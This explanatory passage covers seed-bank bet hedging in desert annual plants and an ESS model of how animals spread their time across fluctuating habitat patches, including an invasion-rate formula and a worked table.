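Cuello and colleagues estimated these quantities from 30 years of field data. They modelled first whether plants reproduce at all in a year with a given rainfall, and then how many seeds they produce if they do. Yearly survival of dormant seeds ranged from 27% in one species to 83% in another. The researchers then simulated each species' seed bank and looked for the germination fraction that no mutant could beat. They did not fit this prediction to the fractions seen in the field.

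The predictions explained 69% of the variation in germination between species, measured on a scale that stretches out fractions near 0 and 1. They were much better at ranking the species than at predicting the fractions, which they usually overestimated. According to the study's regressions, a species with average traits should germinate about 71% of its seeds, but the observed figure is about 43%. An earlier model by Gremer and Venable, which took yields directly from field data instead of predicting them from rainfall, explained less of the variation but had smaller errors overall.

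Cuello and colleagues suggest that the plants face risks missing from the model, such as seed-eating animals, disease and competition from other species. Predicted yields also varied less than the yields estimated from the field, so the model understates the risk of germinating. The model also simplifies by assigning each species one germination fraction for all years. In *Within‐and among‐year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals*, Gremer, Kimball and Venable studied 12 species and also considered whether seeds time their germination to match favourable conditions.

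The differences between species fit the theory. Species whose dormant seeds survive better germinate less, as do species that produce many more seeds in wet years than in dry ones. Species that reproduce more reliably in dry years germinate more. The Desert Laboratory's *bet hedging seed banks* page, using 21 years of data, reports lower germination in species whose reproduction varies more and concludes that delayed germination is a form of bet hedging.

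That correlation could also arise the other way round. *Partial protection from fluctuating selection leads to evolution towards wider population size* argues that a large seed bank protects a species from bad years, so selection may favour genes that make its reproduction more variable. Comparing species at one time cannot show which trait evolved first. The ESS model cannot show this either, because it takes each species' response to rain as given and predicts only the germination fraction that suits it.

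### Choosing where to live

Animals can spread risk over space as well as time. In *Protected polymorphisms and evolutionary stability of patch-selection strategies in stochastic environments*, Evans, Hening and Schreiber (2014) model a population that moves rapidly among several habitat patches. A strategy is the share of time an individual spends in each patch. Growth in each patch fluctuates randomly and slows as the patch becomes crowded.

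In this continuous-time model, fluctuations reduce long-run growth by half their variance. If growth averages 0.4 in every patch and has a variance of 1, a population that uses only one patch shrinks at a rate of 0.1. If it divides its time equally between two patches that fluctuate independently, the variance halves and the population grows at a rate of 0.15 when uncrowded. It can therefore persist even though neither patch could support it alone.

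Let r_x be the uncrowded long-run growth rate of strategy x, and κ_i the strength of crowding in patch i. If residents using x can persist, the invasion rate of a mutant y is

r_y − r_x (Σκ_i x_i y_i)/(Σκ_i x_i²).

The fraction measures how much time the mutants spend in the places that the residents crowd. The table applies this formula to two patches with equal crowding, independent fluctuations, an average growth rate of 1 and a variance of 0.5.

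| Resident's time in patch 1 | Mutant's time in patch 1 | Mutant's invasion rate | Invasion rate with roles reversed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 0.39 | 0.27 | Both persist |
| 60% | 80% | −0.11 | 0.19 | Resident excludes mutant |
| 50% | 80% | −0.05 | 0.26 | Resident excludes mutant |

Evans and colleagues prove that two strategies coexist if each can invade the other. Their numbers keep fluctuating, but the long-run pattern of fluctuation is the same whatever numbers they start with. If one strategy has a negative invasion rate (its growth rate when rare) against an established resident, the resident drives it out from any starting mixture. If two strategies can each persist alone, their invasion rates against each other cannot both be negative, so the winner does not depend on which arrived first. The growth rates of rare mutants therefore determine the outcome in this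 model.

Coexistence may still be temporary, because a later mutant can displace one or both strategies. When all patches are alike and fluctuate independently, dividing time equally among them is an ESS, and it displaces any other single strategy. When patches differ, an ESS can include spending time in a patch where the population always shrinks. For example, if growth in a good patch has a variance of 1, selection favors spending some time in a steady patch where the population declines, as long as the rate of decline is below 0.5. Evans and colleagues left open whether a series of small mutations would lead a population to such a strategy.
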